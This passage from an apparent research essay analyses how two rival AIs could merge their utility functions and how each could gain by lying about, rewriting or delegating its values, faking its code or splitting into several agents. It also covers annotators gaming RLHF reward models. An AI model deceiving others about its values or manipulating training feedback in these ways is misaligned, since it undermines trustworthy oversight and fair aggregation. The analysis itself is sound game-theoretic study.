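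The simple version also rejects some compromises that would raise the total. If one AI values the compromise at 0.9 and the other at 0.4, the compromise totals 1.3 and the lottery totals 1, but the second AI refuses the compromise. Börgers and Postl (2009), in *Efficient compromising*, ask whether any rule can select the compromise whenever the two values add up to more than 1. In their model, each party knows its own value but only the probability distribution of the other's.

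A rule that asks the parties how much they value the compromise and tosses a coin when the reported values add up to too little fails, because any party with a true value above 0.5 would report 1 and any party below 0.5 would report 0. Under a better rule, a party that reports a higher value makes the compromise more likely but gives up some of its chance of getting its own favourite. Börgers and Postl prove that even such a rule can't both make honesty optimal and always choose the compromise when it should. But the best rule that makes honesty optimal loses only about 0.015% of total utility if all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely, and the loss stayed below 0.025% across the 100 distributions they tried.

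These figures assume that the rule can use the known distribution of values and that the parties have equal weights. A merger may not meet these assumptions. Two AIs of alien design would have little basis for estimating the distribution. With unequal weights, the rule that maximises the weighted sum never selects the weaker party's favourite. The weaker party will then always praise the compromise, because the only alternative is its worst outcome.

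### Maximising the smallest utility

Another approach is to make the worst-off party as well off as possible. If the child compares raw utilities, each party gains by appearing badly off. Aziz notes that this rule favours whoever's utilities are most scaled down. Suppose two AIs have square-root utility and one reports half its true utility. The child equalises the two reports,

√x/2 = √(1 − x),

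which gives the liar 80% of the resource. Reporting a tenth of its true utility would get it 99%.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives both parties the same fraction of their largest possible gain, so a party does not benefit from understating all its utilities.

On this scale, a party that claims to be easily satisfied gets less. If two parties have linear utility and one claims that half the resource would satisfy it, that party gets a third instead of a half, because the child overestimates how much closer each unit brings it to its maximum. A party with square-root utility can still gain by claiming linear utility. Against an honest rival with square-root utility, it gets 62% instead of 50%, a little less than the 67% it would get under the Nash product.

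A party that really is satiable does well. When the AI with utility 1 − e⁻ˣ divides 1,000 units with a rival whose utility is linear, it gets about 5.3 units, enough for 99.5% of its maximum utility. If it claimed linear utility, it would get 500 units but gain only the remaining 0.5%.

In *Compromise by “Multimatum”*, Echenique and Núñez (2026) build a common scale from rankings alone. A policy's value to a party is the fraction of all possible policies that the party ranks below it, and the compromise is the policy that maximizes the smaller of the two parties' values. Stakes and attitudes to risk don't affect a ranking, so lying about them has no effect.

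The parties don't have to report their rankings either. The paper is named after a procedure in which the first party offers a set of policies. The second party either picks one or proposes another set at least as large, from which the first party must choose.

Suppose two parties are dividing one resource, and the first offers every division that gives it at least 60%. If the second party accepts, it gets at most 40%. But the offer covers 40% of all divisions, so the second party can instead reject it and reply with every division that gives the first party at most 40%. The first party then takes 40%, and the second gets 60%. To prevent this, the first party has to offer every division that gives it at least half. The second party then gets half whether it accepts or replies.

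Echenique and Núñez prove that the procedure leads to the compromise in a broad class of two-party problems, but they assume that the parties know each other's preferences. Without that knowledge, moderates may gain by posing as extremists. Suppose policies run from 0 to 1 and each party prefers policies closer to its favourite. If the favourites are 0 and 1, the compromise is 1/2. If the second party's favourite is instead 1/2, the compromise is 1/3. This moderate party would get its favourite by convincing its rival that it wants 1. The parties also have to agree on how to measure the size of a set of policies, and the procedure works only for two parties.

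### Partial Allocation

Cole and colleagues make honesty optimal by throwing some of the resources away. Their Partial Allocation rule has three steps:

1. Find the allocation with the largest Nash product.
2. For each party, find the allocation that would have the largest Nash product if that party were absent.
3. Give each party only a fraction of its bundle from step 1. With equal weights, the fraction is the product of the other parties' utilities in step 1, divided by the product of their utilities in step 2.

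A party therefore loses more of its bundle the more its presence lowers the others' utility. Suppose two parties with linear utility share one unit of a resource. The Nash rule gives each half. If either were absent, the other would get everything, so each party's presence halves the other's utility. Each party therefore keeps half of its half, or 1/4 of the resource, and the remaining half of the resource goes unused.

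The rule makes honesty optimal because a party's final utility is

(its true utility in step 1 × the others' reported utilities in step 1) / (the others' reported utilities in step 2).

The party's report can't affect the denominator of this fraction. The numerator is the Nash product with the party's true utility in it, which the child maximises if the party reports honestly.

The rule also guarantees every party at least 1/e, or about 37%, of its utility under the Nash rule, because of the limit from the previous section on how much adding a party can reduce the product of the others' utilities. The exact limit depends on the number of parties. Removing a party costs it 100% of its utility, and under the Nash rule the percentage gains of all the others can't exceed that in total. For a given total, their product grows most if they gain equally, and with n parties it then grows by a factor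 of

(1 + 1/(n − 1))ⁿ⁻¹.

This factor is 2 for two parties and 2.25 for three, and it approaches e as the number of parties grows. Each party keeps at least its Nash utility divided by this factor, which is half of that utility for two equal parties and 44% for three.

Less goes to waste when the parties want different things. In the star system example, the Nash rule gives each AI the 50 systems that suit it, from which it can make 150 units. An AI on its own would make 200 units from all 100 systems, so each keeps 150/200 of its bundle. That leaves each with 112.5 units, more than it could make from an even split without trade.

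A rule that must always be truthful and always come close to the Nash outcome cannot avoid some waste. Cole and colleagues prove that no truthful rule can guarantee every party more than (n + 1)/(2n) of its Nash utility. This limit is 75% for two parties and falls towards 50% as the number of parties grows. The proof needs several goods, because with only one the child could give each party half, which is truthful and wastes nothing.

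Halpern (2026), in *Truthful Fair Division under Stochastic Valuations*, finds smaller losses when indivisible items have random values. For two agents, one truthful rule achieves about 85% of the highest possible total utility on average, whatever the distribution, and for some distributions no truthful rule does better. If honesty only has to be best on average over the other agent's possible values, a rule can get as close to 100% as one likes. As in Börgers and Postl's model, most of the loss comes from requiring that a lie never help.

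### What Partial Allocation doesn't stop

Partial Allocation works for utility functions under which doubling a bundle doubles its value. Cole and colleagues extend it to other functions, but only if the child already knows how quickly each party's returns diminish. The child needs that rate to calculate how much of a party's bundle it must withhold to remove a given fraction of that party's utility.

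A false claim of linear utility therefore still benefits the AI that makes it. Suppose two AIs have square-root utility. If both are honest, each ends up with a quarter of the resource. If one claims linear utility, the Nash rule allots it two thirds, and it keeps 38% of the resource after withholding. The honest AI keeps 15%, and the remaining 47% goes unused.

The waste may also make the merger pointless. If the paperclip and thumbtack AIs divide one resource, Partial Allocation gives each 0.25 with equal weights, or about 0.33 and 0.19 with weights of 60 and 40. Both would rather fight the war described earlier, which was worth 0.54 and 0.36 to them.

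The withheld resources must also stay out of the AIs' reach. Once the child has divided the rest, both AIs would gain by sharing what was withheld. If they expect that to happen, honesty may no longer be optimal, because an AI that loses part of its bundle can hope to get some of it back. The child would have to destroy the withheld resources or give them to somebody whose welfare neither AI cares about.

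### Budgets of intensity

When parties face many decisions, they can show what matters most to them by giving up influence elsewhere. Alessandra Casella's storable votes work this way. In *An experimental study of storable votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006), each voter had one regular vote on every proposal, plus a stock of bonus votes to spend on any of them. The side with more votes won each decision, and ties were broken at random. A voter who multiplied all their utilities by ten would have no extra votes to spend.

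Casella and colleagues rate voting systems on a scale where 0 means tossing a coin for every disagreement and 100% means always siding with whoever cares more. With two voters, ordinary votes score 0 because every disagreement is a tie. Storable votes should score 37% with two decisions and 52.6% with three. With two decisions and stakes ranging from 0 to 100, a voter's best strategy is to spend both bonus votes on the first decision if its stake is above 50, and otherwise save them.

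The researchers tested these predictions on students at Caltech and UCLA, in groups of two, three and six. The students spent more votes on decisions that mattered more to them, but often used different thresholds than the theory predicted. Total payoffs still matched the predictions almost perfectly. But storable votes don't help every group. For three voters and three decisions, the theory predicts a score of 80.7% with storable votes and 85.7% with ordinary majority voting.

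Jackson and Sonnenschein show that with enough decisions, budgets can eliminate nearly all the loss from lying. In their voting example, two agents choose between options a and b. Each agent prefers one option by either 1 or 2 units, and the four possible preferences are equally likely. With only one decision, every agent claims a 2-unit preference. With K decisions, each agent must report each of the four preferences on exactly a quarter of them. An agent that exaggerates a weak preference must then understate a strong one, so it loses more often on the decisions it cares about most.

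Real preferences won't match the quotas exactly, so agents must sometimes misreport. But as K grows, the fraction of false reports shrinks towards zero, and each agent can secure close to its intended utility whatever the others do. The rule needs neither payments nor comparisons between agents' utilities, and coalitions gain almost nothing by coordinating their lies. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected a bound in the original paper's definition of approximate honesty, but the main result still holds.

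Setting the quotas requires knowing how often each agent has each preference. Casella and Gelman (2008), in *A simple scheme to improve the efficiency of referenda*, consider this too demanding for practical use. They suggest giving each voter a single bonus vote to use on one of several referenda. In their basic model, the bonus vote raises expected utility as long as it isn't worth too much compared with a regular vote.

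These schemes do little to help a merger, because the parties choose the child's utility function only once. With no other decision to save votes for, both would spend all their votes on this one and tie. They could divide the merger into parts and vote on each star system separately, but Jackson and Sonnenschein's result assumes that the decisions are independent and that the total value to each party is the sum of the values of the separate decisions. The second assumption fails if returns diminish, because the value of a tenth star system then depends on whether the AI already has nine.

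If the values of the star systems add up, spreading a fixed budget over them resembles the Fisher market of the previous section, where one participant could nearly double its utility by lying. The quotas would also be hard to set, since there are no records of how often an AI such as a paperclip maximiser has a strong preference about a star system. If the AIs supplied their own estimates, they could exaggerate those instead.

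### The rules compared

The table covers two parties with diminishing returns who divide one resource. It assumes that one party reports honestly and that the other can't claim increasing returns. With several goods, a party may also gain by misreporting which ones it wants. "Through the weights" means that a false disagreement point helps only if the parties set the weights according to what each would get without a merger. The same applies to budgets, shares, odds and votes. Under any rule, a party can also use a false disagreement point to threaten to walk away.

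| Rule | Claiming larger stakes | Claiming linear utility | False satiation | False disagreement point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of raw utilities | Gains | Gains | No better than a linear claim | Through the weights |
| Range, sum or variance scale | No gain | Gains | Better than a linear claim | Through the weights |
| Equal slopes at a poverty line | No gain | Gains | No better than a linear claim | Through the weights |
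| Nash product | No gain | Gains | No better than a linear claim | Gains |
| Fisher market or Trading Post | No gain | No gain | No gain | Through the budgets |
| Fixed shares, then trade | No gain at the division | No gain at the division | No gain at the division | Through the shares |
| Random dictatorship | No gain | No gain | No gain | Through the odds |
| Smallest raw utility | Loses; understating gains | Gains | Worse than a linear claim | Only as a threat |
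| Kalai–Smorodinsky | No gain | Gains | Worse than a linear claim | Gains |
| Multimatum | No gain | No gain if preferences are known | No gain if preferences are known | Only as a threat |
| Partial Allocation | No gain | Gains unless the child knows the true shape | Outside the rule's scope | Through the weights |
| Storable votes or linked decisions | No gain | Doesn't arise in yes-or-no votes | Doesn't arise in yes-or-no votes | Through the number of votes |

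## When values can be inspected: self-modification, delegates and extra claimants

Two AIs that can read each other's code don't have to rely on reports of their values, and each would notice if the other falsely claimed to have linear utility. Some exaggeration would still be possible, because inspection can't settle what unit to measure utility in, and an AI that expects to be inspected can change its values beforehand to match its claims.

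### What an inspector could find out

Suppose the thumbtack AI gets a copy of the paperclip AI's program and can run it on any choice. By giving the copy enough choices between gambles, the thumbtack AI could learn the whole shape of the paperclip AI's utility function. The gambles could even be for the whole universe, which an outside tester can't offer, as long as the copy can't tell that the stakes aren't real.

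Reading the code wouldn't reveal a common unit. The inspector might find a line that computes 10√x, but deleting the 10 wouldn't change any of the program's decisions. The parties would still need to choose a common scale or use the Nash product.

Inspecting an AI's real values is also hard. One writer on LessWrong argues that an AI could fake any source code it shows, and that proving the code is real gets harder as both sides become more capable. Another replies that the AIs could build the child together at a site they both monitor, gradually transfer their resources to it, and then shut down. That would guard against theft during the handover, but the child would still have to learn what each party wants.

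Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, suggest that AIs could submit their code to a program that reveals their utility functions and nothing else. They also expect an AI's actions to give away its values, especially if it is spread across light-years, because it would then find it harder to coordinate a pretence.

### Whether there is a utility function to read

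An AI need not store its utility function explicitly, and forum writers disagree about how much this matters for mergers. One objects that the function may be inside a neural network, in a form that is hard to formalise. Another replies that the AIs could merge without formalising it, by isolating the parts of their networks that encode their values and having the child AI optimise a weighted average of those parts' outputs. This writer concedes that the AIs would probably have to look inside those parts to agree on the weights.

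If values turn out to be hard to separate from the rest of the network, the second writer expects AIs with separable values to outcompete the others, because they can merge and coordinate better. This conjecture assumes that making values separable doesn't reduce an AI's intelligence much and that mergers are common enough to matter.

Averaging the outputs would also bring back the problem of units, because a network whose outputs run from 0 to 100 would outweigh one whose outputs run from 0 to 1.

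The forum post *Self-modification as a game theory problem* argues that trusting a rival and trusting one's own successor are the same problem, because an agent can't fully understand another that is as powerful and complex as itself. If so, an AI that can't verify its rival also can't fully verify a successor built to impress that rival. Poor inspection would then make lies harder to catch, but it would also make replacing oneself with a successor riskier.

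### Making the exaggeration true

The economist Thomas Schelling described the basic tactic long before anyone applied it to AI. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants the seller to believe that $16,000 is the limit. True claims are easier to prove than false ones, so the buyer should "make it true" by signing an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

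Schelling pointed out that the seller can undermine this commitment by offering the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. If an AI genuinely rewrites its own values, there is no third party to bribe, so its commitment is stronger than the buyer's.

An AI usually has good reason not to change its goals. A paperclip maximiser will judge a switch to thumbtacks by how many paperclips result, and will normally reject it. Miller and colleagues argue that this changes when other agents can at least partly observe the AI's values and will treat it better for having different ones. In one example, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that has made itself hate any share below $80 will probably get $80, but two such agents will get nothing.

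Switching to linear utility is a milder change, since two linear AIs can still reach a deal. It also works under any rule that divides resources according to the parties' utility functions. Such a rule produces the same division whether a function has been rewritten or misreported without detection. So wherever lying about the shape of a utility function gains a larger share, rewriting the function gains the same share and passes inspection. For the same reason, a strategyproof rule removes the motive to rewrite as well as the motive to lie. These conclusions follow from how the rules work, not from any theory of how AIs behave.

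A forum writer proposes a way to repair a manipulable rule. The child would work out how each party would want to rewrite its own utility function, then apply the rule to the rewritten functions, so that no party has a reason to actually rewrite its own. Another writer objects that the best rewrite for one party depends on what the others do. This objection doesn't apply to the Nash rule when there is a single resource, no fallbacks and no increasing returns, because linear utility is then the best report whatever the rival does. But the repaired rule then gives each party half, even if one of them would be satisfied with far less.

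Rewriting can also go wrong in stages. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that ally by each adopting a half-and-half utility function. A third AI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree, because by their new values the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip. Each change looked worthwhile by the values held at the time, but the outcome is the worst possible one by the paperclip maximiser's original values.

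The AI could have protected itself by making its new self reject any later change that was bad for paperclips. But Miller and colleagues point out that partners have less reason to trust an AI if its old values make its new ones easier to undo.

### Sending someone else to bargain

An AI can keep its own values and send a delegate with different ones. Schelling notes that a delegate can be useful because it may have instructions that others can see it can't change, or because it may have incentives of its own. An insurance company, for instance, can threaten to go to court more credibly than a private driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

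Suppose two AIs with square-root utility divide one unit under the Nash rule, with equal exponents and no fallbacks. Each gets half, which is worth 0.71 to it. If the first AI instead hands everything it owns to a successor with linear utility, and lets the other AI inspect that successor, the successor gets two thirds. This is the share the first AI would have got by falsely claiming linear utility, and by its own values it is worth 0.82.

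The first AI now depends on a successor that doesn't share its caution. Suppose the successor can stake its two thirds on an even chance of 1.4 units. It accepts because the bet is worth 0.7 to it, which is more than two thirds. By the first AI's values the bet is worth only 0.59, less than that AI would have got by bargaining for itself. If the chance of such an offer is above about 49%, sending the successor was a mistake.

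Delegates can also cause harm before the deal is done. If both AIs send linear delegates, the delegates will value an even split and a coin toss for the whole resource equally. If the resource is worth just 1% more when kept whole, both delegates will choose the toss. Each AI's expected utility is then about 0.50, instead of the 0.71 it would get from an even split. Two cautious AIs bargaining in person would have refused the toss, even if they were lying about their preferences.

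Miller and colleagues discuss how an AI might try to avoid these risks by planting a mechanism that restores its old values after the merger. The rival would look for such a mechanism, and so would the rewritten AI, because it would not want to change back.

### What economists found about delegates

*Have your lawyer call my lawyer* (Jones, 1989) models two parties who each choose a negotiator to bargain for them. In the main case, both choose negotiators whose tastes differ from their own, unless the parties have identical tastes. One party may gain at the other's expense, but often both lose. They can't both gain, because the Nash rule applied to their true preferences already puts them on the Pareto frontier.

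Delegates may also misunderstand their instructions. In *Bargaining with Noisy Delegation* (Burtraw, 1993), they sometimes fail to agree as a result, and the dispute goes to another procedure such as arbitration. These misunderstandings reduce the effect of attitudes to risk on the Nash outcome but don't remove it.

A linear delegate isn't always the best one to send. In Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, two nations each divide one unit of resources between a private good and a public good that benefits both. A citizen's utility is

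x₁ + x₂ + t ln(1 − x),

where x₁ and x₂ are the two nations' contributions to the public good, x is the contribution of the citizen's own nation, and t measures the citizen's taste for the private good. In one example, the person who chooses each nation's delegate has a t of 0.2.

| Who bargains | Negotiators' t | Each nation's contribution | Utility of those who choose the delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
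| Nobody; each nation decides alone | None sent | 80% | 1.278 |
| The choosers themselves | 0.20 | 90% | 1.340 |
| Delegates with no say if talks fail | 0.28 | 86% | 1.327 |
| Delegates who decide what happens if talks fail | 0.50 | 75% | 1.223 |

In the last row, both nations do worse than if they had never negotiated. A delegate who cares more about the private good would contribute less if talks failed. This worsens the other side's fallback and strengthens the delegate's bargaining position, so both nations choose such delegates and end up with less of the public good. These delegates have more concave utility than the people who chose them, which alone would weaken their position, but the threat of contributing less more than offsets this.

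When Segendorff lets each side choose how much authority to give its delegate, both give full authority. An AI that rewrites itself has to give full authority, because the rewritten AI also decides what to do if the merger fails. The last row therefore seems the closest match to self-modification, although Segendorff's model is about nations and a public good.

A delegate's contract can have the same effect as a false fallback. *Optimal Delegation in Nash Bargaining* argues for paying a negotiator a small share of the result and a large bonus if the talks fail. Suppose the negotiator gets 1% of whatever it wins, or 0.8% of the whole resource if there is no deal. It then prefers a deal only if it wins more than 80% of the resource, and against a linear rival with no fallback the Nash rule gives it 90%. Its employer keeps 89.1% after paying the negotiator's share. If both sides offer this contract,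 no deal is possible because each negotiator needs at least 80%.

### Do distorted values usually pay?

*What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) proves a much more general result than these examples. In almost every game where players choose from a continuous range of actions and can see each other's preferences, and for almost every kind of distortion, some amount of the distortion gives its holder a higher true payoff. The same holds for hiring delegates whose preferences differ from those of the person hiring them.

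The theorem's reasoning is that a distortion changes both its holder's own choices and how others respond. Near the best choice, a small error lowers the holder's payoff by an amount roughly proportional to the error's square, while the effect on others is roughly proportional to the error itself. A distortion of 0.01 might lose 0.0001 and gain 0.01. Which direction of distortion helps depends on the game, so the theorem doesn't imply that an AI should become more linear or more aggressive.

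Envy is a distortion that often helps. Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi (1997), in *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences*, study players who care about both their own payoff and how it compares with the average. In many symmetric games, including models of arms races, these players get higher material payoffs than players who care only about their own. But this compares players within the same game, and an envious player may still get less than it would have without envy.

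*The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining* shows how a bias toward toughness can also benefit a bargainer when the opponent sees the bias and adjusts to it. *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (2017) finds that "irrationally" tough actors get better bargains but also end up in more wasteful conflict.

Much of this research is about which preferences would spread through a population if the more successful ones multiplied. In *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, Alger and Weibull (2018) conclude from the literature that evolution favours plain material self-interest only when preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed. Two AIs that show each other their code meet neither condition. Inspection makes it harder to lie about values, but it also makes it worthwhile to have different ones.

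Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) reach a more hopeful result in *Evolution of Preferences*. When people can observe each other's preferences, only efficient outcomes can be stable. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes one way newcomers can displace an inefficient population. They cooperate efficiently with each other and treat everyone else as the existing population does. This strategy is more complicated to learn and carry out, which may keep it from spreading.

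It isn't clear that either result helps with mergers, since a merger happens once and leaves no later generations in which bad values could die out. The theorem about delegates doesn't need generations, because one party can choose a delegate deliberately.

### Becoming several parties

With equal exponents, the Nash rule counts parties, so a party can gain by becoming several. Suppose a paperclip AI with linear utility splits into two AIs that both want paperclips, and they face one thumbtack AI. If nobody has a fallback and x is the total share that goes to paperclips, the Nash product is

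x × x × (1 − x),

which is largest at x = 2/3. Nine paperclip AIs would get 90%.

An AI can also get around a common utility scale by splitting in two. Under relative utilitarianism, adding a second AI with the same goal has the same effect as doubling the first one's utilities, which rescaling was supposed to prevent. If all the AIs have square-root utility, two that share a goal together get 80% of the resources against one rival. Random dictatorship is strategyproof, but if each AI is equally likely to be chosen, the pair still has a two-thirds chance of deciding the outcome.

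Good fallbacks limit the damage from splitting. In the earlier war example, equal exponents gave the paperclip AI 0.59. If it splits in two and the halves' fallbacks add up to the original one, it gets two thirds of the savings from peace instead of half, for a total of about 0.607.

An inspector would easily spot two identical programs. But the paperclip AI could make one successor that wants red paperclips and another that wants blue ones. They would be different agents with real preferences of their own, and the original AI would be just as satisfied because it doesn't care about colour.

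There may be no correct way to count the parties. If eight billion humans bargain with one AI and every individual counts equally, the AI gets almost nothing, but it gets half if humanity counts as one party. Counting parties also puts those that cooperate at a disadvantage, since two AIs that merge early and then meet a third would get half between them instead of two thirds.

### Using old values

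The child could use the values each AI had on some earlier date, before it foresaw a merger. An AI that has since adopted linear utility would gain nothing by it, and one that has since split would still count as one party.

It may be difficult to find out what an AI used to value. Its old code can disappear, and an AI could forge it. Miller and colleagues tell a story in which an AI suspects its past self of giving it false memories. Behaviour from long ago is better evidence, but it may have been a performance. They suggest that an AI on Earth might expect to meet others eventually, and choose how to treat life here partly for the signal it sends them.

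A suitable date might not exist. Engineers who expected their AI to merge one day could give it linear utility from the start, so the child would have to examine the engineers' values instead. The rule would also ignore changes that had nothing to do with bargaining, such as an AI correcting a mistake in how its makers specified its goals.

### Using resources or strength

Basing the weights on resources, or on the odds of winning a war, removes the gain from splitting, because two halves own no more than the whole. An AI can still gain by adopting linear utility. Suppose two AIs with square-root utility and no fallbacks have exponents of 0.6 and 0.4. If the weaker one switches to linear utility, its share rises from 40% to 57%.

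Parties can also change what they own before they bargain. *Risk Sharing and Strategic Choice* (Daley and Sadowski, 2025) models two people who choose risky assets and then pool them, such as farmers who plant different crops and share the harvest. They would insure each other best if one crop did well in wet years and the other in dry years. But under the Nash rule, each farmer's share of the benefit also depends on what their own crop would be worth without pooling, and a more valuable crop brings a larger share. This gives each farmer a reason to plant a crop that is better on its own but worse for the pair.

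For AIs, the equivalent might be weapons. Suppose two linear AIs will divide one unit under the Nash rule, and each can spend 0.05 of it on weapons that raise its own fallback from 0 to 0.15. If only one does so, it gets 0.55 and its rival gets 0.40. If both do, each gets 0.45, less than the 0.50 each would get if neither had weapons.

Some forum writers predict an arms race of this kind. Others expect rational AIs to avoid the race by agreeing on what each could build and dividing resources as if each had already built it. One suggestion for estimating each other's potential strength is to fight a war in 1% of the universe, or simulate one, and accept the result as binding. An AI whose advantage is a secret weapon would lose that advantage by revealing it, so its rival would first have to promise it a larger share if the weapon proved real. One sceptic suspects that an information gap large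 enough to start a war would often prevent such a promise too.

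## Exaggerated preferences in training language models

Developers already combine conflicting preferences when they train a language model on feedback from people who disagree, although nobody has yet merged two rival AIs. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators see two responses to a prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer uses these choices to fit a reward model that scores responses, then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses without drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

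### How pooled comparisons become a voting rule

Under the standard reward model, an annotator picks response A over response B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. The chance of picking A is 50% when d is 0, 73% when d is 1, and 95% when d is 3. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. Developers usually pool all the annotators' choices, as if they were noisy reports of the same opinion.

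If the annotators really disagree, pooling their judgments works like an election. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that with unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, the fitted model ranks responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count here is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

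Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The Borda count is 70% for B and 60% for A, so B gets the highest score although most annotators prefer A. If slightly more than a third of the majority pretend to prefer C to B, B's count falls below 60% and A gets the highest score. This is the earlier lie of scoring a compromise low, told with rankings instead of numbers.

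Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the individual choices with a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores. The model then ranks responses by how many of these votes they win. In the example, A wins both of its votes, so the majority does not need to lie.

### Exaggerating through consistency

A single comparison doesn't show how strongly an annotator prefers the winner, but the standard model infers strength from repeated choices. Someone who picks A over B 73% of the time appears to value A 1 unit more than B, and someone who picks A 95% of the time appears to value it 3 units more. Multiplying a utility function by 3 therefore changes how often someone picks each option, although it wouldn't change their choices between gambles. The randomness in people's choices sets the unit, which makes it doubtful for comparing people, since someone who chooses consistently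 may care no more than someone who wavers.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that annotators can gain influence by exaggerating their preferences. In their model, the trained system picks each of two responses as often as the annotators do overall. Suppose one annotator prefers A by 1 unit of utility and another prefers B by the same amount. If both answer honestly, the system picks A half the time. If the first annotator instead always answers A, the system picks A 63% of the time.

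Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a larger multiplier is always better for the annotator. A real annotator can reach the limit of this exaggeration by picking the same response every time. Once everyone does this, nobody can gain by exaggerating further, and the pooled method becomes strategyproof. As with a cap on reported stakes, the answers then carry no information about how strong the preferences are.

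This seems to conflict with the Borda example, where annotators gained by lying although all their choices were already consistent. The two cases differ in how the trained system uses the scores. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume it picks between two responses at random, in proportions that match the annotators' votes, so a false vote for C over B only makes a bad choice more likely. If the developer instead trains the system to give the top-scoring response almost every time, a small lie can change which response scores highest. Halpern and colleagues warn that strong optimisation can magnify small errors in the scores in this way.

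Inconsistent answers may also come from people who have no real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two feedback datasets and found that inconsistency biased the results instead of averaging out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm on 18.6% of prompts. A developer who gives consistent annotators more influence would therefore change many results and also reward anyone who pretended to be certain.

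### Submitting whole reward models

The closest match to a weighted-sum merger comes from Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*. Several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities, share the cost of training one model. Each group reports its size and a complete reward model, and the provider maximises

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ − penalty,

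where w is a group's reported size, v is the average reward it assigns to the trained model's responses, and the penalty grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Rewards can't be negative, and each group's must either add up to 1 or have a maximum of 1. A group therefore can't multiply its whole reward model by ten.

A group can still lie about the reward for its least favourite response. Suppose there are two responses, A and B, which the starting model gives equally often, and two groups of equal size. The first group values A at 1 and B at 0.5, and the second values A at 0 and B at 1. With a standard penalty, honest reports produce a model that answers A 38% of the time. If the first group claims that B is worth 0 to it, the model answers A 50% of the time. The lie raises the first group's true value from 0.69 to 0.75 and lowers the second group's from 0.62 to 0.50.

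Sun and colleagues prove that a group gains from this kind of lie no matter what the other groups report, provided that its rewards aren't all equal and its lowest is above 0. If its lowest reward is already 0, the group can still usually gain by adjusting its other rewards.

Groups can also overstate their size, which has the same effect as multiplying their rewards. In one simulation, three groups of sizes 4, 5 and 3 care about helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The table shows what happens when the first group inflates its size and the others report theirs honestly.

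| Claimed size of first group | Its value from the model | All groups' total value | Its value minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (true) | 1.05 | 6.94 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 1.05 | 6.94 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 3.54 | 4.68 | −1.83 |
| 12 | 4.00 | 4.00 | −2.51 |

By tripling its claimed size, the group gets the best model it could have, and the other two get nothing.

The last column shows Sun and colleagues' remedy, which charges each group for the value the others lose because of its presence. Without the first group, the other two would get a total value of 6.51. If the first group reports its true size, they get 5.89, so it pays 0.62. If it reports triple its size, it pays 6.51 for a model worth 4.00 to it. With these payments, no group can do better than by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. If errors in processing a reward model are at most ε for any response, a group of size w can gain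 at most 2wε by misreporting its reward model.

Calculating the payments takes a lot of compute, because the provider needs to know what model it would have trained without each group. With n groups, this requires n extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest stopping these runs early or substituting intermediate versions of the main model. Their payment formula also requires the objective to be a sum, so it doesn't work for the Nash product.

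The experimenters tested both kinds of lie using Llama-2 7B, a small language model, with one group that valued harmlessness and another that valued humour. To save computing time, they blended models trained for each goal instead of training a new one for every report. Exaggeration raised the liar's value, and the payments removed the gain. The test shows that exaggeration can work on a real model, but because the experimenters chose the lies themselves, it doesn't show whether anyone would try it.

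### Taking the median

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, look for a remedy for exaggeration that doesn't use payments. They assume that each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, such as humour or caution, and that labellers can answer comparisons as if their weights were different.

In the simplest example, response A has half a unit of each of two features, and response B has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. One labeller wants only the first feature and the other wants only the second. If both answer honestly, the total favours A, which is worth 1/2 to each. If the first labeller pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, the total favours B. The first labeller's true utility then rises to 3/4, and the other's falls to 0.

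A single liar can do far more damage in a large group. Suppose everyone else wants a feature that only A has, while B has a lot of a feature that nobody cares about. The liar slightly prefers B, and claims to want that feature as intensely as the rules allow. B is then chosen, and nearly all the possible welfare is lost. This works only if the honest labellers' preferences are weak. In the proof, there are k − 1 honest labellers, and each one's preference is only 1/(k − 1) as strong as the permitted maximum, so one liar can match all of them together.

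Kleine Buening and colleagues address exaggeration by fitting a separate reward model for each labeller and taking the median weight on each feature. If five labellers put weights of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3 on humour, the median is 1. It stays at 1 if the last labeller claims 300 or the second claims −100, though either claim would move the average a long way.

The median removes the motive to lie only if the language model can adjust each feature independently, for instance by becoming funnier without becoming less cautious. Their own two-response example fails this condition, because choosing more of one feature there means accepting less of the other. Even when the condition holds, errors in estimating the weights leave some room for manipulation. The most a labeller can gain is at most a constant times

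κ√(d/n),

ignoring logarithmic terms. Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons each labeller makes, and κ is smaller when those comparisons cover the model's possible behaviours well. Four times as many comparisons halve this limit.

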